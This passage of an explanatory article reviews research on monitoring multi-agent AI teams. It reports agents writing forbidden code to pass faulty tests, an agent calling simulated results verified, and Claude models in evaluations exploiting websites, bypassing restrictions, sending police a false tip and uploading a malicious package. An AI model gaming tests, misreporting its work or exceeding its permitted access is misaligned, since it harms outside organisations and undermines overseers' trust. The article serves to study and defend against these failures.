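For training and testing, the researchers recorded teams that solved maths problems, wrote programs or researched questions. They kept 1,158 successful runs, each with a correct answer, no tool errors and no step that another language model considered out of place. The 1,114 failed runs came from two sources:

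- **Injected errors:** The researchers rewrote one step of a successful run so that it contained an error, and kept the result if the run then failed. In one example, a program has passed all its tests, but the altered tester reports that they failed. The decisive step is known because the researchers created it.
- **Natural failures:** Five calls to a language model proposed possible decisive steps, and three further calls checked each proposal. The researchers accepted a step if at least two of the three checks confirmed that it contained a real and substantial error, that this error caused the failure, and that no earlier error had done so.

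In the first of two training stages, the auditor learned from pairs of unfinished runs that differ by a single step. One run stops just before the decisive error, so the right answer is "continue", and the other includes the error, so the right answer is an alarm. The second stage rewarded the auditor for identifying the correct step and agent, with partial credit for a nearby step.

Zhang and colleagues tested the auditor on 332 runs that they had kept out of the training. Their published scores imply these results:

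| Run | Auditor's response | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | alarm with the correct step | 97 of 163 |
| Failed | alarm with another step | 32 of 163 |
| Failed | no alarm | 34 of 163 |
| Successful | false alarm | 4 of 169 |

The best large commercial model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the correct step in 54% of the failed runs, not far below the auditor's 60%. But it raised a false alarm in 43% of the successful runs, compared with the auditor's 2.4%.

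In practice, a larger share of the alarms would be false, because about half of the test runs failed and a working team should fail less often. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, the auditor would raise about 40 justified alarms and 22 false ones. Even this is probably optimistic, because the successful test runs were unusually clean. The researchers had removed every run with a tool error, whereas real teams often recover from one. Three of the four false alarms in the test occurred in maths runs in which an agent corrected itself.

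The auditor may also be better at finding artificial errors than natural ones. All the failed programming runs and most of the failed maths runs had injected errors, while most of the failed research runs had natural ones. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises missed and misplaced alarms, the auditor scored 79 for programming, 77 for maths and 49 for research. The research tasks may be harder, but an engineer should expect results closer to 49 than to 79.

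The paper reports that, on Who&When, the auditor found the correct step in 57.69% of cases, compared with 37.21% for another DeepSeek model. These percentages cannot refer to the same number of runs, since the first matches 15 out of 26 and the second 16 out of 43. Presumably, each percentage covers only the runs in which that model raised an alarm. In that case, the auditor was more often right when it raised an alarm but did not find more errors.

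### How early the warning comes

AgentForesight detects an error that has already happened and predicts that the run will fail because of it. The step it identified as the error was, on average, 0.59 steps away from the labelled one. This average does not measure how quickly it raised the alarm, because it can identify step 3 as the error when the team has already reached step 8. None of the paper's main scores measures this delay.

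How much an alarm can save depends on when the errors occur. In the programming runs, which averaged ten steps, most decisive errors came in the second half, so even an immediate alarm would have saved little. The research runs tended to go wrong early. An alarm also comes too late if the decisive step sends an email or deletes a file, because the auditor reads each step only after it has happened. For such actions, engineers need a check that holds the request, like the checks in the code-review team.

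### Repeated actions and missing evidence

Simple rules can detect some signs of trouble without a trained model. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that raise a warning when a team repeats an action, stops finding new sources, lacks evidence for its answer or has several tool failures in a row. In one run, the team searched for the same poem twice and kept reopening the same two websites, making no progress even though every call technically succeeded.

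The researchers ran a team of three agents on 165 research questions. It gave a usable answer in 98 runs and failed in 67. The simple rules warned of slightly more failures than AgentForesight but raised far more alarms in successful runs:

| | AgentForesight | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with an alarm | 129 of 163 (79%) | 56 of 67 (84%) |
| Successful runs with an alarm | 4 of 169 (2%) | 27 of 98 (28%) |

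The comparison is rough, because the tasks and the definitions of "successful" differed. Li and colleagues counted a run as successful if the team produced a usable answer, but only 12 of the 30 such answers they checked were correct, so many of the 27 warnings may have been justified. The rules are a sensible first filter because they take very little computation and don't need labels of decisive errors. A model such as AgentForesight could then be run only on the runs that trigger a warning, although this would not catch failures that involve neither repetition nor missing evidence.

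In the failed runs that had a warning, the team used on average 58% of its tokens (the units of text a model processes) after the first warning. Stopping at the warning would have saved those tokens, but it would also have ended the 27 runs that went on to produce an answer. Li and colleagues tried a milder response on ten tasks, in which a warning made the team vary its searches or open a source. Eight of the ten runs gave a usable answer, compared with 62% of the earlier runs at the same level of difficulty. With only ten tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

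A warning helps only if it leads to a useful response. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of these, no agent acted on it. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified. Even when the team responded to a problem, it never fully removed the error. Typically, it made a new plan based on the same false belief, and the problem returned in another form. A response to an alarm should therefore correct the agents' beliefs as well as their next actions.

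### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that testing each agent on its own, even thoroughly, can mislead engineers who are trying to avoid some of these failures. The study consists of 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or dishonestly, by writing code that passed the test, which the instructions forbade.

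Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The increase came from an extra sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and not from teamwork. With this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated without it. One sentence in a prompt changed the behaviour of the same model, which is a good reason to count prompts as part of the configuration.

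The teammates' work had an even larger effect. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. If a check blocks bad work but leaves it where other agents can read it, the method may still spread, so removing rejected code from the record seems safer.

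Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and no submission was marked as accepted. Over four rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters reached only 12%.

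Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, but none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks did. All the problems had the same kind of trap, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures do not measure how often cheating starts in ordinary teams.

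Testers can also vary the shared record, and planting a cheat in it is a form of fault injection. The planted material has to be realistic, though. Agents copied a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. A tester who used only handmade examples would have greatly underestimated how often agents copy cheats.

### Tests that reached real websites

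The real world is the most realistic test environment, but tests there can do damage. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what its Claude models had done to outside organisations. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, in which it claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

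In several earlier incidents, the testers did not know how their test environment was configured. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic notes in its assessment that each incident involved a single Claude instance, so the incidents are not evidence about teams. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, so the false instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

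A simple run-time test would probably have revealed the misconfiguration. Before each evaluation, the test software can try to contact an outside address, and cancel the evaluation if it gets an answer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a form of run-time enforcement that Anthropic has added, a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

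Cutting off the internet makes evaluations less realistic, since a copy of a website can't reproduce everything the live one does. But testers often only need to see what an agent attempts. If it submits a false tip to a copy of the police website, they learn almost as much as they would from the real one, without sending the police a false tip. They mainly need realistic content, such as pages, messages and code from actual operation, which they can load into an isolated copy. Such tests would also fill a gap in the existing collections, because none of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined changed anything in an outside system.

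When a test requires a live website, testers can let agents read pages but hold every request that would change something until a person approves it. This would have stopped the police tip, but it would not have stopped a model from bypassing a restriction to read public data, so testers also have to limit which pages agents may open.
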